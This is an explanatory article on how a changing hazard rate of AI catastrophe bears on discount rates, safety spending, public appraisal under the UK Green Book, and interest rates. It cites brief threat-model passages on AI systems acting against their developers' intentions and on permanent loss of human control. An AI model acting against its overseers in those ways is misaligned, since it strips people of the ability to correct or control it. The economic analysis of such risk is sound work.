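# How a Changing Probability of Catastrophe Affects Present Decisions about Advanced AI

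## Hazard rates and what it means for a catastrophe's probability to change

Economists and philosophers who study catastrophic risk ask how the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster should affect present decisions, such as what to save and build, how much to spend on safety, and how quickly to develop a dangerous technology. Advanced AI has made the question more pressing because some researchers think it could cause such a disaster within decades or even years. Much of the mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that describes how the chance of failure builds up over time, and the rest comes from the economics of growth and saving.

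Suppose a government must decide whether to pay for a tidal barrier that takes forty years to build and protects nobody until it is complete. Its advisers put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe with no recovery at 10 percent over the next 75 years, roughly the period covered by surveys that ask for a probability "by 2100".

The advisers need to say when the danger comes, because the 10 percent total isn't enough to settle the decision. If all of the danger falls in the next ten years, there is a 90 percent chance that anyone will be around to use the barrier when it opens, and a government that waits ten years before starting will know whether people have survived to use it. If all of the danger falls in the last ten of the 75 years, AI poses no threat until after the barrier has opened and given at least 25 years of service, and the government learns nothing about survival by waiting.

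### The hazard rate and the survival formula

The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard path is the hazard rate as it changes over time. If the hazard rate in year 50 is 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in year 50, as seen from today, is less than 1 percent, because the catastrophe may happen before then.

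The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. Over a short stretch of time dt, a world that has lasted until t has a chance λ(t)dt of ending, so S falls by λ(t)S(t)dt. This gives dS/dt = −λ(t)S(t), starting from S(0) = 1, and the solution is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right).$$

The integral, which sums the hazard rate over the period, is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H). *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), uses the same formula and points out that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard stays finite. A hazard rate that never drops below some fixed positive level, however small, therefore makes catastrophe certain eventually.

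*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March removes the chance of one in April. The cumulative hazard and the probability are nearly equal when both are small. As they grow, the cumulative hazard exceeds the probability by more and can rise above 1. A 75 percent probability, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386.

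A constant hazard rate is the simplest case. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains it through radioactive decay. An isotope has the same chance of decaying at every moment, so its survival curve falls exponentially and can be summarized by a half-life. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month has a half-life of 69 months, a bit under six years. Little about AI suggests a constant hazard, though, and the interesting questions are about what happens when λ(t) changes.

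### One total, several hazard paths

The advisers' 10 percent probability of catastrophe over 75 years implies a survival probability of S = 0.9, so the cumulative hazard is H = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Spreading this hazard evenly over the 75 years gives a rate of 0.14 percent a year. Concentrating it in the next ten years gives a rate of 1.05 percent a year for that decade, seven and a half times as high, and zero afterwards. The table also includes a path with all of the hazard in the last ten of the 75 years.

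| Hazard path | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | 40 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.14% a year throughout | 98.6% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Early | 1.05% a year in years 1–10, then zero | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Late | zero, then 1.05% a year in years 66–75 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

For the barrier, the gap at year 40 between 90 and 100 percent is noticeable but probably not decisive, because ordinary uncertainty about construction costs could easily outweigh it. The gap grows with the total probability of catastrophe. If the advisers had said 50 percent, the chance of reaching year 40 would be 69 percent on the even path and 50 percent on the early one. Even at 10 percent, the value of safety spending depends more on timing than the value of the barrier does. A programme that takes fifteen years to produce anything is worthless on the early path but could be very valuable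 on the late one.

Some AI scenarios concentrate the hazard in a much shorter period than this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a "takeoff period" in which AI systems rapidly become more capable, and its baseline assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if nobody slows development down. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The hazard rate over those months averages about 0.35 a month, which would give even odds of catastrophe within two months if it held steady. Nobody has measured the 75 percent figure. Gan, who also uses it, traces it to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

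### Why a stated probability changes

Suppose the advisers return some years later and say the probability of catastrophe by the same date has dropped from 10 percent to 5 percent. The government would want to know why, because different reasons for the drop call for different responses.

The danger itself may have changed, as when people's actions alter the hazard path. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviews how several global risks have changed since he wrote his book on the subject. He judges that nuclear risk has risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war. He also judges that climate risk has fallen because efforts to cut greenhouse gases have put the world on a lower emissions path than it would otherwise have followed.

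The probability of a catastrophe can also change because people learn more about the danger, even if the danger itself stays the same. Ord's example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. For forty years the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a one-in-six chance of something worse than 4.5°C. The UN's climate science panel then narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Extreme warming became less probable, although nobody had made the climate safer. Ord calls this kind of change "not causal, but evidential".

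Finally, the probability may have fallen because a dangerous period passed without harm. On the early path in the table, the probability of catastrophe by year 75 is 10 percent today and will be zero in ten years if no catastrophe has happened by then. This doesn't require anyone to reduce the danger or learn anything about it. On the even path, the hazard is the same every year, but 25 years without a catastrophe still lower the probability from 10 percent to 6.8 percent because fewer years remain before year 75.

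It is easy to mistake a change in our estimate of the hazard for a change in the hazard itself, because each year we survive is evidence that the hazard is low. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines a statistical version of this problem. When researchers pool many tasks that AI agents attempt, the failure rate can appear to fall as a task goes on, even if the hazard within each task is constant, because the high-hazard tasks fail early and those still running are mostly easy. We can observe only one world, but uncertainty about which hazard it faces has a similar effect on our estimate. If the hazard is constant at either 2 percent or 0.1 percent a year, and both are equally likely, our best estimate is 1.05 percent. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher hazard falls to about 41 percent, which lowers the estimate to 0.87 percent even though the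 true hazard has not changed.

If a government's policy lowered the hazard, the government has reason to keep that policy. If better evidence lowered the estimate, the policy may have done nothing. If the high-risk decade has passed, precautions designed for it are no longer needed, but the barrier is a better investment than before.

### Disasters with and without recovery

A recoverable disaster, such as Covid-19, is a large loss of output or life after which society continues and can rebuild. An unrecoverable catastrophe is one from which no return is possible, and human extinction is the clearest case. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list two others: a collapse that permanently destroys the capacity to restore civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's direction, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.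 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction within AI accidents, between "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, and "bounded" loss, which people can eventually reverse. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the playbook cites, defines loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control", which could describe either kind.

The survival formula applies to both kinds of event, but S(t) means something different for each. For an unrecoverable catastrophe, it is the chance that anything is left to value at time t. For a recoverable disaster, it is the chance that no such disaster has happened by then. People live on after a recoverable disaster, though poorer, and may face another, and the government may still want its barrier. The two kinds of event also need separate hazard rates, and a high rate for one does not establish a high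 rate for the other. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone proposing a pathway to extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, which is much harder than showing that AI could cause severe disruption.

Evidence is also scarcer for unrecoverable catastrophes. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord observes that societies usually manage danger by trial and error, and that measuring a one percent chance properly takes hundreds of trials or more. Repeated trials are impossible for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

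A hazard rate is harder to apply to permanent loss of control than to extinction. It assumes that the catastrophe happens at a particular moment, but institutions might hand over authority to AI systems gradually. A modeller can date the catastrophe to the point at which restoring human control stops being realistic, but people living through it might not notice when that point passes.

### Hazards that decisions can change

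An exogenous hazard is one that the decision-maker cannot change. Natural extinction risks are close to exogenous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the geological record and the survival of other mammal species, that these risks amount to less than one chance in 870,000 a year. An endogenous hazard depends on the decision-maker's choices. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI system, and in one calculation a year of research multiplies later hazard rates by about 0.36. Economic activity can instead raise the hazard, as in a case in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) where the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption.

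Whether a hazard is exogenous depends on who is deciding. A small country building a tidal barrier can do little about frontier AI and may reasonably take λ(t) as given, but the United States can't take it as given. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study competition to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, and find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technical matters. A company in such a race controls its own part of the hazard but has to take its rivals' part largely as given.

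State risk accumulates the longer we stay at a given level of technology. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. If nobody can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology. In slides on their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who appears to have originated the distinction, calls this step risk. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without treatment carries a small chance of death, which is state risk, while surgery carries a larger chance all at once.

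AI development can involve both. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use has a chance each month of acting against its developers' intentions, and training a stronger one adds a further danger for each unit of capability gained. If F is the level of capability and Ḟ the speed at which it rises, the hazard rate before any protection from safety research is

$$\lambda = h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F},$$

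where h(F) is the state part and k(F)Ḟ the transition part. How speed affects the total depends heavily on the balance between the two.

### Putting a value on an uncertain future

To turn a hazard path into a decision, economists need some way of adding up good and bad outcomes at different dates. The usual one is expected discounted utility. Utility, u(c), measures how well off people are when they consume an amount c. The modeller takes utility at each future date, multiplies it by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it, shrinks it according to how far off it is, and adds everything up:

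$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,S(t)\,u(c(t))\,dt.$$

ρ is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. It must exclude the risk that a catastrophe happens first, because S(t) already accounts for that risk and including it in ρ would count it twice. The formula also assigns zero value to the world after a catastrophe, which is appropriate for extinction but wrong for a recoverable disaster.

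Risk aversion, γ, is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. In the standard utility function, that value is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. γ also describes how a person responds to gambles. Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their consumption, and someone with a γ of 2 refuses it.

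Risk aversion describes trade-offs between being richer and being poorer, but models of extinction also require a measure of how much better it is to be alive than dead. Modellers often derive this from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the risk avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group pays $10 million and expects to save one life, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to die for that sum. The figure describes behaviour when the risk is tiny and the rest of society carries on as before, so using it to value a 10 percent chance that everyone dies extrapolates far beyond the choices it was based on.

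## Discounting the future because it may not arrive

The survival probability in the formula for expected discounted utility already acts as a discount for catastrophe. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), the economist Menahem Yaari worked out what this implies for a person who doesn't know when he will die. The same steps apply to a society that doesn't know whether or when a catastrophe will end it.

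### From an uncertain end date to a discount rate

Let T be the date of the catastrophe. If everyone knew T, the value of the future would be the discounted utility between now and then:

$$\int_0^T e^{-\rho t}\,u(c(t))\,dt.$$

Nobody knows T, so the modeller averages this total over every date at which the catastrophe might come. Utility at date t counts only in the cases where T is later than t, and those cases have a combined probability of S(t). The average is therefore the expected discounted utility from the previous section, and the weight on a unit of wellbeing at date t is

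$$D(t) = e^{-\rho t}S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t [\rho + \lambda(s)]\,ds\right).$$

A discount rate is the proportional speed at which such a weight falls. Here that speed is

$$-\frac{D'(t)}{D(t)} = \rho + \lambda(t),$$

which is the effective discount rate. With pure time preference of 0.5 percent a year and a hazard of 0.2 percent, the weight on future wellbeing falls by 0.7 percent a year.

A constant hazard affects the weights exactly as extra impatience would. But when the hazard changes, the discount rate differs from year to year, and the weight on a distant date depends on all the rates between now and then.

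Yaari also showed that insurance can cancel the effect for an individual. A company that sells fair annuities keeps the money of customers who die and pays the survivors an extra return equal to the hazard of death. This makes up for the chance of not living to spend the money. A society can't offset its own hazard this way, because nobody would be left to pay or collect on a contract against human extinction.

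### The weight on years 5, 20 and 60

Suppose the probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe is 10 percent over the next 50 years, and the hazard is zero after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.105, the same as for the advisers' 10 percent over 75 years. The early path puts all of the hazard in the first ten years, the even path spreads it over all 50, and the late path puts it in years 41 to 50. With no pure time preference, the weight on each year is the probability of surviving to that year.

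| Hazard path | Hazard rate | Weight on year 5 | Year 20 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.05% a year in years 1–10 | 94.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Even | 0.21% a year in years 1–50 | 99.0% | 95.9% | 90% |
| Late | 1.05% a year in years 41–50 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three paths have the same cumulative hazard by year 60, so they give that year the same weight. But the timing of the hazard affects how year 60 compares with earlier years. On the early path, a government that discounts only for the chance of not surviving should value a benefit in year 60 as much as an equal benefit in year 20. On the late path, it should value the benefit in year 20 about 11 percent more.

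Converting the total into a single annual rate of 0.21 percent would hide this. The rate would give the right weight for year 50 on every path, but on the early path it would give year 20 too much weight, creating a false reason to prefer year 20 to year 50. If the analyst kept applying the rate after the danger had passed, year 60 would get a weight of 88 percent instead of 90.

These differences are small compared with the effect of ordinary impatience. A pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent a year would cut the weight on year 60 from 90 percent to 49 percent on all three paths. For most public projects, the choice of ρ therefore matters more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and people disagree about ρ for moral reasons unrelated to AI.

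### Discounting for extinction without impatience

Many philosophers and economists reject pure time preference. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose work in the 1920s founded the modern theory of saving, called discounting future enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The research centre CETEx argued for a rate of zero in its submission to the UK Treasury's 2026 review of discounting, because any positive rate favours the consumption of present generations over that of future ones, which is hard to justify morally.

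This objection does not apply to the hazard part of the effective rate. A pure time preference of 1 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year, each on its own, both give the wellbeing of someone living a century from now a weight of 37 percent. The time preference gives that weight even if the person is certain to exist, whereas the hazard gives it only because there is a 63 percent chance that nobody will be alive then. If people are alive, their wellbeing counts in full.

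The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, rejected pure time preference but discounted future wellbeing at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the possibility of extinction. At that rate, humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century. The review chose the rate by judgement rather than measurement.

Stern later helped to give the practice a formal basis. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, start from the original position, a thought experiment in which someone chooses between policies without knowing which person they will be. For a finite population, fairness means an equal chance of being each person. When extinction may cut the population short, the paper's condition is that the chances are equal conditional on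 a person's generation coming into existence. The chooser then maximises the expected sum of everyone's utility, in which a generation with a 90 percent chance of existing gets 90 percent of the weight of one that is certain to exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern call this weighting extinction discounting.

Extinction discounting also addresses a technical problem with treating all generations equally. If the future is infinite and every generation has the same weight, total utility can be infinite, and comparing infinite totals doesn't help in choosing a policy. This kind of difficulty led the economist Kenneth Arrow to accept some discounting, "perhaps reluctantly", according to Chichilnisky and colleagues. With extinction discounting, the total is finite if survival probabilities fall fast enough to make the expected number of people who ever live finite, and if each person's utility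 has an upper and a lower limit.

The condition on survival probabilities holds if the hazard is constant, but it can fail if the danger is temporary. With a constant annual hazard λ, people can expect to exist for 1/λ years, which is 1,000 years at Stern's 0.1 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. On all three paths in the table, the hazard instead falls to zero after a dangerous period. There is then a 90 percent chance of surviving forever, and with a steady population the expected number of people is infinite. Extinction discounting reduces the weight on later generations by a tenth, but it no longer guarantees a finite total. Someone who believes that the danger from AI is temporary therefore needs another way to keep the total finite, such as a small amount of pure time preference or a limit on how long civilisation can last.

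### What the UK Treasury allows for catastrophe

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) sets out the UK government's rules for appraising public spending. The Treasury last updated it on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. It is unusual in having had an explicit allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate, and the recent changes show how hard such an allowance is to interpret.

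Official rates usually apply to consumption, measured in money, so they include a term for economic growth, because an extra pound does people less good if they are richer. With risk aversion γ and consumption growing at a rate g, this term is γg, and the effective discount rate becomes ρ + λ + γg. HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) added 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for "catastrophic risk" and 2 percent for growth, giving 3.5 percent. For benefits to health and life, it left out the growth term and used 1.5 percent, the nearest official equivalent of ρ + λ. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the Treasury also asked for a second calculation that dropped pure time preference but kept the catastrophe allowance, which is the position Stern took.

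The 1 percent in the guidance can't be an annual probability of extinction. That would imply a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century, compared with 9.5 percent at Stern's rate. The guidance's example of a catastrophic risk is disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project, and it adds a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. According to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, the 1 percent combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities".

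Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1 percent but justifying it differently, purely as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to be largest when people are already well off. They deal with obsolescence by adjusting a project's expected benefits, and they leave out individual mortality. They account for large economic disasters with a separate adjustment of minus 0.5 percent.

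In the derivation above, the chance of catastrophe raises the discount rate. Here it has a minus sign because Freeman and Groom are considering disasters that people survive. With their recommended risk aversion of 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If there is a 10 percent chance that a disaster will have halved everyone's consumption by the time a guaranteed benefit arrives, the expected weight on the benefit is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.4, or 1.14, so the risk makes the benefit more valuable. If the same 10 percent is a chance of extinction, the weight is 0.9, and the risk makes the benefit less valuable.

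With growth of 1.5 percent, Freeman and Groom's formula gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875 percent, before the risk premium. They compared this with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, and settled on 2 percent. Adding the 1 percent risk premium gives a headline rate of 3 percent. For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommended a premium of minus 0.5 percent, for a total of 1.5 percent. A benefit of £100 in 30 years has a present value of £41 at the headline rate and £64 at the lower one.

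The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The new rate matches the total that Freeman and Groom proposed, but that doesn't prove the Treasury has adopted their interpretation of the 1 percent. If it has, the official rate no longer contains a separate allowance for extinction. Either way, whether to add an AI hazard to the headline rate, or subtract one from it, depends on what the 1 percent is for.

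### Why an uncertain hazard makes the rate fall

The discussion so far has assumed that the hazard path is known. In practice, a government might believe that the hazard is constant but not know how high it is. Using the average of the possible hazards as a fixed discount rate would then give too little weight to the distant future.

The earlier example had two equally likely hazards, 2 percent and 0.1 percent a year, with an average of 1.05 percent. The chance of surviving to year t is the average of the two survival probabilities:

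$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.02t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.001t}.$$

In year 50, the first term is 0.184 and the second is 0.476, so the chance of survival is 66 percent. Most of that comes from the low-hazard case. If people have survived, the probability that they face the higher hazard is 0.184/0.660, or 28 percent, down from 50 percent at the start. The expected hazard in year 50 is then 0.28 × 2 percent plus 0.72 × 0.1 percent, or 0.63 percent.

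| Year | Probability of the higher hazard, given survival | Effective hazard | Weight on that year | Weight at a fixed 1.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 28% | 0.63% | 66% | 59% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.35% | 52% | 35% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.14% | 42% | 12% |

The same thing happens with any set of possible constant hazards. The effective hazard at date t is the average of the possible hazards, each weighted by how likely it was to let people survive that long. High hazards lose weight faster than low ones, so the average falls, at a speed equal to the variance of the hazards under the current weights. The more uncertain a government is about the hazard, the faster its discount rate should decline, and if it knows the hazard exactly, the rate should be constant.

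Peter Sozou derived this result in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) to explain why people in experiments discount short delays more steeply than long ones. He showed that this pattern makes sense if the risk of losing a reward is constant but unknown, although it looks irrational if the risk is constant and known. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight on year t is 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic curve that psychologists had fitted to their data. Omar Azfar made a closely related argument in *Rationalizing hyperbolic discounting* (1999).

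A declining discount rate can lead people to make plans and then abandon them, as when someone resolves to save next year but changes their mind when it comes. In the two-hazard example, this doesn't happen as long as the government learns from its own survival. Today, the government gives year 50 a weight equal to 80 percent of year 20's. If it reaches year 20 and updates its beliefs because it has survived, it will still give year 50 a weight of 80 percent relative to year 20. If it went back to the original 50–50 odds, it would use 76 percent and might drop a project it had been right to start.

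Martin Weitzman had reached a similar conclusion about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, the average of the two discount factors for year 100 is about 0.18. That corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, well below the 4 percent average. Weitzman's method was controversial because Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the rate rise with time. The two later reconciled their results by accounting for how much an extra pound is worth in each case. The argument about hazards doesn't have this problem, because it averages probabilities of survival, and averaging is the only correct way to combine those.

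Governments already use declining discount rates because long-run economic growth is uncertain. Freeman and Groom, who calibrated this uncertainty with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, recommend 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent for years 76 to 125. They advise against any standard schedule beyond 125 years because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. A government that also wanted to allow for an uncertain extinction hazard would need a further declining term.

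Their warning applies to hazards too. In the two-hazard example, reducing the lower hazard from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the weight on year 1,000 from 18 percent to 45 percent, although nobody could distinguish between those two values using a few decades of experience. The distant future's weight depends almost entirely on the lowest hazard that the government takes seriously and the probability it gives that hazard. With Sozou's exponential distribution, the possible hazards extend down to zero and the expected length of the future is infinite, so the total may not be finite, as Chichilnisky and colleagues need it to be.

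The argument also assumes that the hazard is constant. If the danger from AI grows as systems become more capable, surviving the years before the most capable systems arrive is little evidence about the danger afterward. On the late path above, people are certain to survive the first 40 years, so their survival is no evidence about the decade that follows. A declining discount rate is justified when past and future hazards have the same cause, which is doubtful for AI because the technology changes every few months.

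### When the decision changes the hazard

The effective discount rate takes the hazard λ(t) as given. This is reasonable for a transport ministry choosing between two railways, because neither will affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. When the decision itself changes the hazard, taking λ(t) as given is a mistake that can reverse the recommendation.

On the early path, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in the first decade and zero afterwards. If V is the value of everything from year 11 onwards if people survive, its expected value today is 0.9V. A safety programme that halves the hazard during the decade would reduce the cumulative hazard from 0.105 to 0.053, raising the chance of survival from 90 to 94.9 percent and the expected value by 0.049V. An analyst who applies a fixed discount rate will miss this gain completely, because the programme's only effect is on the survival probability,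 which the analyst has taken as given.

A higher hazard makes the safety programme a better investment, even though it makes the railway a worse one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the decade is 50 percent instead. The railway, which opens in year 20, is then worth half of what it would be without the danger, down from 90 percent. But halving the hazard now raises the chance of survival from 50 to 71 percent, which is worth 0.21V, more than four times as much as before.

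A higher hazard doesn't always strengthen the case for safety spending. The example assumes that the danger ends after ten years. If it continued, people who survived the first decade might die in the next, so V would be smaller. How much a government should pay to lower the hazard depends on what happens after the first decade and on the cost of the programme.

The same mistake can make a dangerous project look attractive. If deploying an AI system early raises the annual hazard by 0.1 percentage points for ten years, it reduces the expected value of everything after year 10 by about 1 percent. An appraisal with a fixed discount rate would count the system's economic benefits but leave out this loss. Raising the discount rate because the hazard is high would make matters worse, since a higher rate favours projects with quick returns, including those that add to the danger.

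The academic case for extinction discounting doesn't cover these decisions. Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that the process causing extinction is exogenous, so a government can use their result to weigh generations whose chances of existing it can't affect. But most of the extinction risk that people worry about is human-made. The natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite is at most about a thousandth of Stern's 0.1 percent, so nearly all of Stern's figure must represent dangers that somebody could reduce, even if a particular ministry couldn't.

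A government can avoid the error by including the part of the hazard that its decision can't change in the discount rate, and counting the decision's effect on the rest among the project's costs and benefits. Freeman and Groom point out that for any adjustment to a discount rate, some adjustment to expected benefits gives the same present value, so either method can work if the analyst counts each effect once. For the largest projects, including those that might change the growth rate of the whole economy, they recommend setting aside the standard discount rate and analysing the effects on welfare directly. Decisions about how fast to develop advanced AI seem to belong in that group, since they could change both economic growth and the chance that anyone is alive to benefit from it.

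## Saving, investment and interest rates under a changing risk of disaster

A guaranteed benefit is worth more if it may arrive after a disaster that people survive, and less if it may arrive after extinction. This affects the price of government bonds, which are close to a guaranteed benefit. People who expect to live through a disaster want savings to fall back on, so they buy more bonds, which pushes the interest rate down. People who expect extinction have less reason to save, so they will lend only at a higher rate.

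Most economic research on the subject concerns disasters with survivors, and it began as an attempt to explain the stock market.

### Disasters that people survive

In 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that American shares had earned far more than ordinary risk seemed to justify. Consumption had varied so little from year to year that reasonably risk-averse investors should have accepted a much smaller extra return for holding shares instead of safe debt. Thomas Rietz argued in 1988 that the extra return compensates investors for the risk of a rare and severe disaster, such as a depression. Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006, using international data on large economic declines to estimate the probability of a disaster, and found that it could account for the extra return.

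The same risk affects the safe interest rate. Consider a bond that pays one unit of consumption after a short time dt. Its price is the value people put on a unit then, relative to a unit now. If nothing happens, that relative value falls by ρdt because of impatience and by γg dt because people are growing richer, where g is growth in normal times. A disaster happens with probability λdt and multiplies the value of an extra unit by m. The bond's price is therefore 1 − (ρ + γg)dt + λ(m − 1)dt, and the interest rate is

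$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \lambda(m-1).$$

If the disaster permanently removes a fraction b of everyone's consumption, m is (1 − b)^(−γ). With γ = 3 and a loss of 40 percent, m is 0.6^(−3), or 4.63, so an extra pound is worth 4.63 times as much to people after the disaster as before it. A 1 percent yearly chance of such a disaster lowers the safe rate by 0.01 × 3.63, or about 3.6 percentage points. If the rate would otherwise have been 4 percent, it falls to about 0.4 percent.

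This calculation assumes that everyone permanently loses the same share of their consumption, that the bond still pays in full, and that growth in normal times stays the same. It also leaves out ordinary year-to-year fluctuations, which lower the rate slightly in every case.

Long-term bond yields depend a good deal on whether the loss of consumption from a disaster is permanent. If consumption recovers fully within ten years, only a disaster in the last ten years before a 30-year bond's payment is due affects the value of that payment. The 30-year yield would then fall by less than a third of 3.6 points.

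### The change of sign at extinction

After extinction nobody values an extra unit of consumption, so m is zero and the interest rate is ρ + λ + γg, the effective discount rate on consumption from the previous section. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction therefore raises the safe rate by 1 percentage point. The formula assumes that lenders care only about consumption while people exist and that the hazard doesn't change growth in the meantime. How bad people think extinction would be affects how much they will pay for safety but not the interest rate, because owning a bond has no effect on whether extinction happens.

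The table gives the change in the safe rate, in percentage points, for a 1 percent yearly chance of each event.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Permanent loss of 20% | Permanent loss of 40% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.67 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.95 | −3.63 | +1 |
| 5 | −2.05 | −11.86 | +1 |

A fall of nearly 12 points for a 1 percent risk of a survivable disaster is hard to believe. The size of the fall depends heavily on γ, which has no influence on the effect of extinction.

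Real dangers may combine the two. Suppose that with γ = 3 an event kills some people and costs the survivors 40 percent of their consumption. The chance of surviving with less is a reason to save more, while the chance of dying is a reason to save less. These motives cancel when the chance of dying in the event is about 78 percent. Similarly, a 1 percent yearly chance of a 40 percent loss would offset the effect of a 3.6 percent yearly chance of extinction on the interest rate, so someone who looked only at the rate would miss the extinction risk.

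### A disaster probability that moves

A constant probability of disaster can explain why shares pay more than bonds, but not why share prices swing so much when no disaster occurs. To explain those swings, economists let the risk change over time. In Xavier Gabaix's 2012 model, both the probability of a disaster and the damage it does to dividends can vary, but only the damage varies in his numerical calibration. *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* (Wachter 2008, final version 2013) instead varies the probability.

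In her model, consumption usually grows smoothly, and disasters arrive at a yearly rate λ that follows

$$d\lambda = \kappa(\bar\lambda - \lambda)\,dt + \sigma_\lambda\sqrt{\lambda}\,dB.$$

The first term pulls λ back towards its average, λ̄. If κ is 0.08, half of any gap closes in just under nine years. The second term adds random shocks, which grow larger as λ rises. The probability therefore stays low most of the time but occasionally climbs very high. Wachter sets the average at 3.55 percent a year, or roughly one disaster every 28 years. The disasters she has in mind are wars, financial crises and changes in government policy; the rate would be far too high for extinction.

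Wachter's other innovation is to use recursive preferences, which separate people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to let consumption vary from year to year. The standard utility function, power utility, uses γ for both. Economists measure people's willingness to shift consumption between dates by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which power utility fixes at 1/γ. Wachter sets the elasticity at 1 while keeping γ at 3. People who are more willing to shift consumption need a smaller change in the interest rate to do so. In her formula, a 1 percent chance of a 40 percent loss lowers the safe rate by 1.85 percentage points, compared with 3.63 under power utility.

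This difference determines whether share prices fall when the danger rises. Suppose dividends move with the square of consumption, so that a 40 percent fall in consumption cuts dividends by 64 percent, and suppose λ rises permanently by 1 percentage point. With Wachter's preferences, the safe rate falls by 1.85 points and expected dividend growth falls by 0.64 points. The premium investors demand for holding shares rises by 2.32 points, because shares lose value when investors need money most. The dividend yield equals the safe rate plus the share premium minus expected growth, so it rises by 1.11 points. If the yield was 4 percent, it rises to 5.11 percent, which means the share price falls by 22 percent. The price falls less if investors expect λ to return gradually to its average.

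With power utility and the same γ, the safe rate falls so much that the dividend yield drops by 0.67 points and share prices rise on the bad news. High share prices would then tend to come before high returns, the opposite of what happens in reality.

Shares are riskier when the probability of disaster, λ, varies, because they fall when λ rises, even if no disaster follows. Investors with recursive preferences dislike losing money when their prospects worsen, so they require a higher expected return for this risk, in addition to what they require for the risk of disaster itself.

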